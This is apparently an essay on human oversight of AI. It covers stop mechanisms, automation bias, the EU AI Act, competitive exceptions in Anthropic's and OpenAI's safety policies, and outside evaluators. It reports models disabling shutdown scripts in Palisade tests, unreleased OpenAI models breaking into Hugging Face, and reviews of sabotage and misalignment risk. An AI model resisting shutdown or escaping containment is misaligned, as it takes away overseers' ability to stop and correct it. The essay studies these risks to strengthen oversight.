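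The Philadelphia case also shows a weakness in using capability to decide what to monitor. OpenAI's August rule required monitoring for training and tests with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule like that would probably have left out Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. Haiku 4.5 could still bother a police force because it had live internet access. Anthropic has since suspended such access for all its internal evaluations.

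Public disclosure has become faster, at least at OpenAI. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. It disclosed the 20 September incident five days later. Such reports are useful to researchers, but they don't replace phoning whoever runs the affected system.

### What would prove that people can stop it?

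Human override is the tested ability of people to interrupt, correct or shut down a system in time to prevent harm, and a button on a screen is very little evidence of that ability.

| What people need | What would prove that they have it |
|---|---|
| Authority | The person on duty can stop Heron without asking anyone, and staff who stopped it over a false alarm have not suffered for it |
| Information | That person can work out what Heron is doing from records that Heron cannot alter |
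| Time | The measured time from the first sign of trouble to a full stop is shorter than the time the harm takes |
| A working stop | Everything ends when somebody uses it, including programs that Heron has started elsewhere |
| A safe state | Staff know what condition the stop leaves things in, and can carry on from there |
| Drills under realistic load | The stop works unannounced, at night, with several alarms at once |

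The trading firm Knight Capital lacked several of these on 1 August 2012, when faulty software began sending millions of unwanted orders to the US stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the orders began, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by trying to fix it by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

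In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car nominally had a human override, since an operator sat behind the wheel and could have braked at any moment, but its warning came too late for the operator to act on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, however, and warned the operator, who had been looking at a phone, only 0.2 seconds before impact.

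A stop or handover that works for one system can also fail when many need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut across much of San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion, a problem that a drill with a single car would not have revealed.

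### Supervisors miss failures

Even with enough time and a working stop button, people often fail to step in because they trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

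Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

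Both experiments were artificial, and the students had little at stake. But Heron's supervisors are worse off in one way, because they may watch it work correctly for months before anything goes wrong. A company can measure the problem by slipping staged failures into normal work and counting how many its supervisors catch. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also helps, because the system should pause if a supervisor does nothing, but it doesn't protect against a supervisor who glances at an alert and marks it false.

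### Models that interfere with the stop

The studies of automation bias assume that a machine stops when somebody presses the button. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, describes tests of whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down. The researchers gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script so that they could finish, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

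Researchers disagree about what this means. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. That is good evidence against a drive to survive, at least in this setting. It is less reassuring for the people who have to stop a system, because ordinary workplace instructions are often ambiguous, and a model could still disable a shutdown mechanism in order to finish its task.

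Under either explanation, the stop should act on something the model can't reach, such as the computing power it runs on, for the same reason that a monitor should be independent of the system it watches. Drills should also include a model instructed to resist, because a drill with a cooperative model doesn't show whether the stop works against resistance.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system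 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This covers most of what an override needs. But Article 14 doesn't limit how long a stop can take or explicitly require drills, so a company might comply by installing a stop button that nobody has tried on a running system. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so the duty wouldn't have covered OpenAI's training run in September.

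Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Until then, most organisations will have to set their own default.

### If nobody has tested the stop

A sensible default is that a system may not take an action on its own if the action could cause harm faster than people can respond. If nobody has tested how quickly people can respond, the organisation should assume that they will be slow.

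Suppose Heron pays a company's suppliers, and the company could bear losing $10,000 to a fault. If a faulty Heron could send out money at a steady rate until somebody stopped it, the highest safe rate per minute is $10,000 divided by the number of minutes it would take to stop it.

| What the company knows about its stop | Minutes until Heron stops | Most that Heron may pay out per minute |
|---|---|---|
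| Drills show an alert after 12 minutes, a decision within 30 and a stop within 35 seconds | 43 | About $235 |
| In the last real incident, the automatic stop failed, as OpenAI's did in September | 162 | About $62 |
| Nobody has tested it, and someone will look in the next morning | 960 | About $10 |

So the company doesn't have to ban Heron from making payments when it can't prove that people can override it. It can cap the damage instead. It also has a reason to run the drill, because a good result would let Heron pay out more than twenty times as much. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, so even a team that followed a 30-minute rule perfectly would have lost around $300 million.

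A cap doesn't help with actions that do all their harm at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a customer's medical records. These need a person's approval beforehand. Often the company can delay their effects instead. If deleted files stay recoverable for a week and large payments are held for an hour, people have time to notice a mistake, and Heron can keep working.

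The best objection to this default is that some useful work has to happen faster than people can approve it. An AI that defends a network against an automated attack can't wait half an hour for permission. The default allows much of this work, because it limits actions by how much harm a mistake would do before someone reversed it. If the AI disconnects one laptop by mistake, someone can reconnect it later. Wiping the laptop or shutting down a hospital's whole network by mistake could do far more harm. Some delay in defence will remain, and an attacker could exploit it. An organisation that finds this unacceptable has a strong reason to test properly whether people can stop the system and, if they can, to allow it to do more.

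An automatic stop could respond much faster than people can, and a company may rely on it once tests show that it works. For the worst harms, though, the company should base its plans on the time people would need if the automatic stop failed. On 20 September, OpenAI expected a run to stop automatically, but people had to end it.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a system often doesn't make it safe, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A car that switches itself off in the fast lane of a motorway is more dangerous than one that keeps going. Engineers of driverless cars therefore plan for a minimal risk condition. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the car might pull onto the shoulder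 or stop in its lane. A highly automated car has to reach this condition without help, since it may have no driver.

Choosing the right condition is difficult, as an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car hit her too, then stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to get out of traffic, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman trapped underneath about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a good rule, but staying put would have been far better here. A faulty AI system is likely to choose the wrong response in the same way, by misjudging what has just happened.

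Heron's safe state depends on the job. If it is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, an abrupt stop could leave both copies unusable, so it should return to the last saved version before it halts. If it manages a hospital's stock of medicines, it could stop placing unusual orders, let routine ones continue under fixed rules, and give the pharmacists a list of everything outstanding. The pharmacists must still know how to do the ordering themselves, which is much less safe to assume after Heron has run for three years than in its first month.

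A company could also abuse this argument, since almost any shutdown is inconvenient and a manager can describe inconvenience as danger. Before approval, the team that wants to put Heron in charge of the medicines should therefore have to name the safe state, show in a drill that staff can get there, and say how long the hospital can stay in it. If they can't find a safe state, Heron may advise the pharmacists but shouldn't place the orders, because the hospital would be relying on a system that nobody could safely switch off.

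## Should a gate stay closed when competitors go ahead?

A hospital that keeps Heron away from its medicine orders doesn't lose much if the hospital across town uses it. AI developers are in a harder position, because a company that holds a model back may lose customers, money and researchers to a rival that doesn't. If the rival also has weaker safeguards, holding the model back could leave the world less safe.

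Anthropic said it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 mainly because competitors might go ahead if it paused. Earlier versions had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on all developers' models. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each has a reason not to do so alone. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

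The company also had practical reasons. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but the evidence kept coming out ambiguous. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, for example, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. A single company might also be unable to build some of the protections for later levels. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security standard for model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

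### From version 2.2 to version 3

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

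*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research group GovAI, says the exception had grown over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version of the policy on, an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could be enough.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
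|---|---|---|
| A model can help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least enough security to stop state-level thieves | Ambitious security projects, central logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and an outside review. Security against states is a recommendation for the whole industry |
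| ASL-3 safeguards are required but not ready | Interim measures. If those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until the security is ready | No general duty to pause |
| Hacking | Under assessment, with no threshold | Not among the listed thresholds |

Anthropic changed what it promises for more capable models without weakening the safeguards it already had. It now separates its own plans from "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" that it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals in areas such as security, and grades its own progress toward them.

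Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now begins with looser ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. This also reverses the default when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The strict requirements used to stay in force in that case, whereas now Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

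### When Anthropic still has to wait

Appendix A of the current policy lists Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay if it falls short? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
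| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

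The duty to delay when clearly ahead is sensible, because a leader can wait without letting a careless rival overtake it. But the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in the case that people worry about most, when it is level with its competitors and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and it can't say that all its competitors are careful. It does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

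Outsiders can't easily tell whether either duty to delay is already in force. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, partly because of models it expected to build, so it may well have a highly capable model soon. It would still need clear evidence about what its competitors will soon have, and they publish little about unreleased models.

### OpenAI's exception

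OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- it judges that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
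- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework divided AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. On paper, OpenAI's clause is stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless developer, a duty the footnote did not place on Anthropic. That duty should prevent a race all the way to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum level of protection to the behaviour of the least careful company, which is the outcome Anthropic warned about.

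OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected a decision. Someone watching for a public notice could therefore miss that competitors' behaviour had influenced a launch.

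### Does one more model add much danger?

Both companies' clauses rely on the argument that one more model adds little risk. The argument is fairly good for misuse. If someone has published the weights of a model that helps amateurs make a weapon, an amateur whom Heron refuses can use that model instead, so strict limits on Heron prevent less harm. They may still prevent some, because the other model may be harder to use or less reliable.

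The argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes by acting on its own. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, poor containment at another company would not have made Hugging Face any safer. If two companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the total risk is about 2%, and either company can remove about half of it by being careful, whatever the other does. OpenAI's clause covers every capability the company fully tracks, including AI self-improvement, where much of the danger comes from models acting on their own. Limiting the clause to misuse would be better.

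Even for misuse, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each of the five can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk, but together they have doubled it.

### The case against following competitors

Critics can argue that an approval gate is useful only if it stays closed when a company is tempted to open it, and a competitor's launch is one of the strongest temptations. A promise of caution that lapses when competitors are careless gives the least protection during a race, when tests are most likely to be rushed. The company making the exception also judges whether its rivals are careless, and it has an interest in finding that they are.

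People had also relied on Anthropic's earlier promise. An employee might have joined because of it, or a legislator might have seen less need for a law. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was. They add that many people seem to have read it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The footnote was public, but it was attached to a paragraph about how the company changes its policy, while the promise was in the summary's first sentence.

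Each company can cite the others as a reason to go ahead. Many developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so if Anthropic says that a promise to pause is unrealistic, its competitors have an excuse to drop theirs. Williams and Freund worried that competitors might drop the promise without adding the reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. A real pause would also have been a costly signal that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem.

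### Is an honest report better than an empty promise?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is misleading. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, though it believed it would then lose its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Although their first reaction to the new policy was negative, Williams and Freund preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

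The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold fits this explanation, because it came after the most burdensome consequences were gone. But AI had also improved a great deal by then, so the change in incentives may have had little to do with the announcement.

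In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms even if its marginal risk is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, the report must also cover:

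- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much that comparison influenced the risk assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Risk Reports have the advantage that they can inform people every few months, whereas people learn how much a promise to pause is worth only when somebody tests it. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause. Anthropic also writes the reports itself, although its board and Trust must approve any that depend heavily on marginal risk. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

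I think the defenders are right that Anthropic should not have left in place a promise it didn't intend to honour. But this doesn't explain why it dropped its open-ended promise to pause without promising a fixed one. It could, for example, have promised to wait 30 days after crossing a major threshold while outsiders read the evidence. OpenAI held back work on its most capable models more than once in 2026 without waiting for competitors to do the same, so short pauses are clearly possible, though they are weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year.

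### When does it pay to match a rival?

A payoff table shows what the disagreement depends on. Two companies each choose whether to hold a model back or go ahead. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for one company, counting both its business and its concern for safety.

| Outcome | A company that mainly wants to win | A company that mainly wants safety | A company that mainly wants to win, when each can check on the other |
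|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds, the rival goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| It goes ahead, the rival holds | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Both go ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How likely the rival must be to hold before holding pays | Holding never pays | More than 50% | More than 10% |

A company that mainly wants to win does better by going ahead, whether its rival waits (4 instead of 3) or goes ahead (1 instead of 0). Two such companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting.

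A company that mainly wants safety would rather hold if its rival holds, but it doesn't want to hold alone. Say holding is worth 3 if the rival also holds and 0 if it doesn't, while going ahead is worth 2 if the rival holds and 1 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the rival holds, holding is worth 3p on average and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding is therefore better when p is above one half. Two such companies could both go ahead simply because neither trusts the other to hold.

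Verification helps even a company that mainly wants to win, as the last column shows. The company loses little by waiting, because it can quickly find out if its rival goes ahead and then follow. It also gains little by cheating, since the rival would soon follow. Holding is then worth 0.8 + 2.2p and going ahead is worth 1 + 0.2p, so holding is better when p is above 10%. This works only if each company can notice a breach before the other builds a decisive lead.

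The zero for holding alone represents Anthropic's claim that pausing alone is worse than joining in. If a lone pause would prevent accidents or prompt governments to act, a company that mainly wants safety might value it at 1.5, and should then hold regardless of what its rival does. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have shown whether a lone pause would do more harm than good. That probably depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the nearest careless rival is.

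### A shared limit on capability

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all developers would observe. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Every company would therefore face an approval gate at the same level of capability.

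OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. A small change in the score can accompany a large change in what models can do, so the developers would have to set a limit precisely.

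Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more able than people) can surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules partly so that careful companies would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal matches the outcome in the payoff table where both companies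 hold, but it leaves out the checks that would make that outcome stable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures. A limit on loss would treat two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals because their losses are almost the same, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

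If such a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they are likely to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". That is a serious objection, because the limit would then restrict measured loss without restricting the danger. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable, and a company could improve its score by choosing code that is easier to predict.

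Loss could still be useful alongside other measures, which is how Pachocki proposed using it. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a speed limit aimed more directly at AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their computing power. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure consistently across companies.

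Checking any of them would require companies to reveal things they want to keep from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but a rival deciding whether to hold back would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the best evidence for them.

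### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Public support from AI companies' leaders for slowing down has already led to an antitrust suit. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that independently make similar choices have not made an agreement, so public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of one by itself. A deal to delay products would be much riskier, even if the motive were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that this could not justify the ban.

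A company can reduce the legal risk by publishing its own conditions for delay without negotiating them, as Anthropic does in Appendix A. But a promise to wait if competitors are careful too also invites them to hold back, and a plaintiff could describe it that way. This legal uncertainty may discourage companies from holding the talks needed to agree on a common measure. Regulators could help by issuing guidance, for example that companies may share safety test results but not launch dates or prices.

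Two companies could also avoid exchanging most of the sensitive information by giving an evaluator access to both. The evaluator would tell each company only whether the other was below the agreed limit. This would protect trade secrets and give the companies less chance to coordinate on anything else, but both would have to trust the evaluator.

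## Can outside reviewers or governments hold a gate closed?

The evaluator in that arrangement could tell two companies that one of them had crossed a limit, but could not make that company stop. AI companies have invited in several outside reviewers. None whose terms are public can prevent a launch, but governments can. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to take a model off the market.

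The table orders outside checks by what the developer has to do.

| Power | What the developer has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Nothing | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Access to evidence | Show outsiders internal material, within agreed limits | METR's team inside Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI |
| Required reply | Answer questions, or face a penalty | The European Commission's demands for information |
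| Delay | Wait before launching | The US government's early access to new models, for companies that volunteer |
| Prohibition | Hold the model back or withdraw it | The US export-control order of June 2026, and the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn |

### METR's October review

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that a misaligned model, trusted with sensitive work, commits sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. If a model did turn out to be misaligned throughout, Anthropic rated the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to succeed.

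Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models to behave.

That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe unnoticed, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05% (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5). If the next model is more capable and the second figure rises to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is fifty times higher even though alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

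The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but say they changed none of their conclusions.

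METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in a review published in May. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research, but only because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The report relied on a staff survey that METR found too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

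METR has also gone further than Anthropic on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic declared five days later that it had met its research threshold, but the declaration was partly about future models, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed anyone's mind.

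### Who picks the reviewer, and when the review arrives

Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions hold: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. Since Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it also largely decides when a review is required.

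The rules for choosing a reviewer are stricter. Anthropic must consult its board and get the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people must also have no relative, partner or housemate at the company. Reviewers should know how safety tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so a firm that gets all its income from Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify.

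The timetable is the weak part. Anthropic gives the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore appear as late as 37 days after the board receives a decision that two executives have already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this.

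In practice the wait has been longer. METR commented on Opus 4.6 three months after customers began using it. METR published its reviews of the July models in October and November, after Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Outside reviewers can test a model before release, but this testing has been limited. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model. It based its assessment mostly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

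Some critics think METR can't do this job however good its timetable. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

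METR's reviews partly answer the concern about capture, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The concern about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has so far had little reason to revoke METR's access, since METR has agreed each time that the overall risk was low. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a reviewer saying that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

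### Reviewers with desks inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to change. Nobody with that power backs the evaluators, so the comparison fits their access much better than their authority.

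Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. That is a real gain over the terms of the October review, although Anthropic can still require redactions.

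How much redaction matters depends on the subject. Almost nothing important to the conclusions was redacted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents might go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But most of the best evidence was redacted from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

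OpenAI followed with a pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish some |
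| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

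That last restriction is a significant weakness. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and the danger from a model inside the company is the one outsiders are least able to check for themselves.

Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

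The most promising term lets Transluce take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee gets the full report without redactions, including anything about unreleased models. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision, so an assessor that can't stop a launch can at least warn the board's committee. This works as a gate only if the warning arrives before the launch, and the published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for it.

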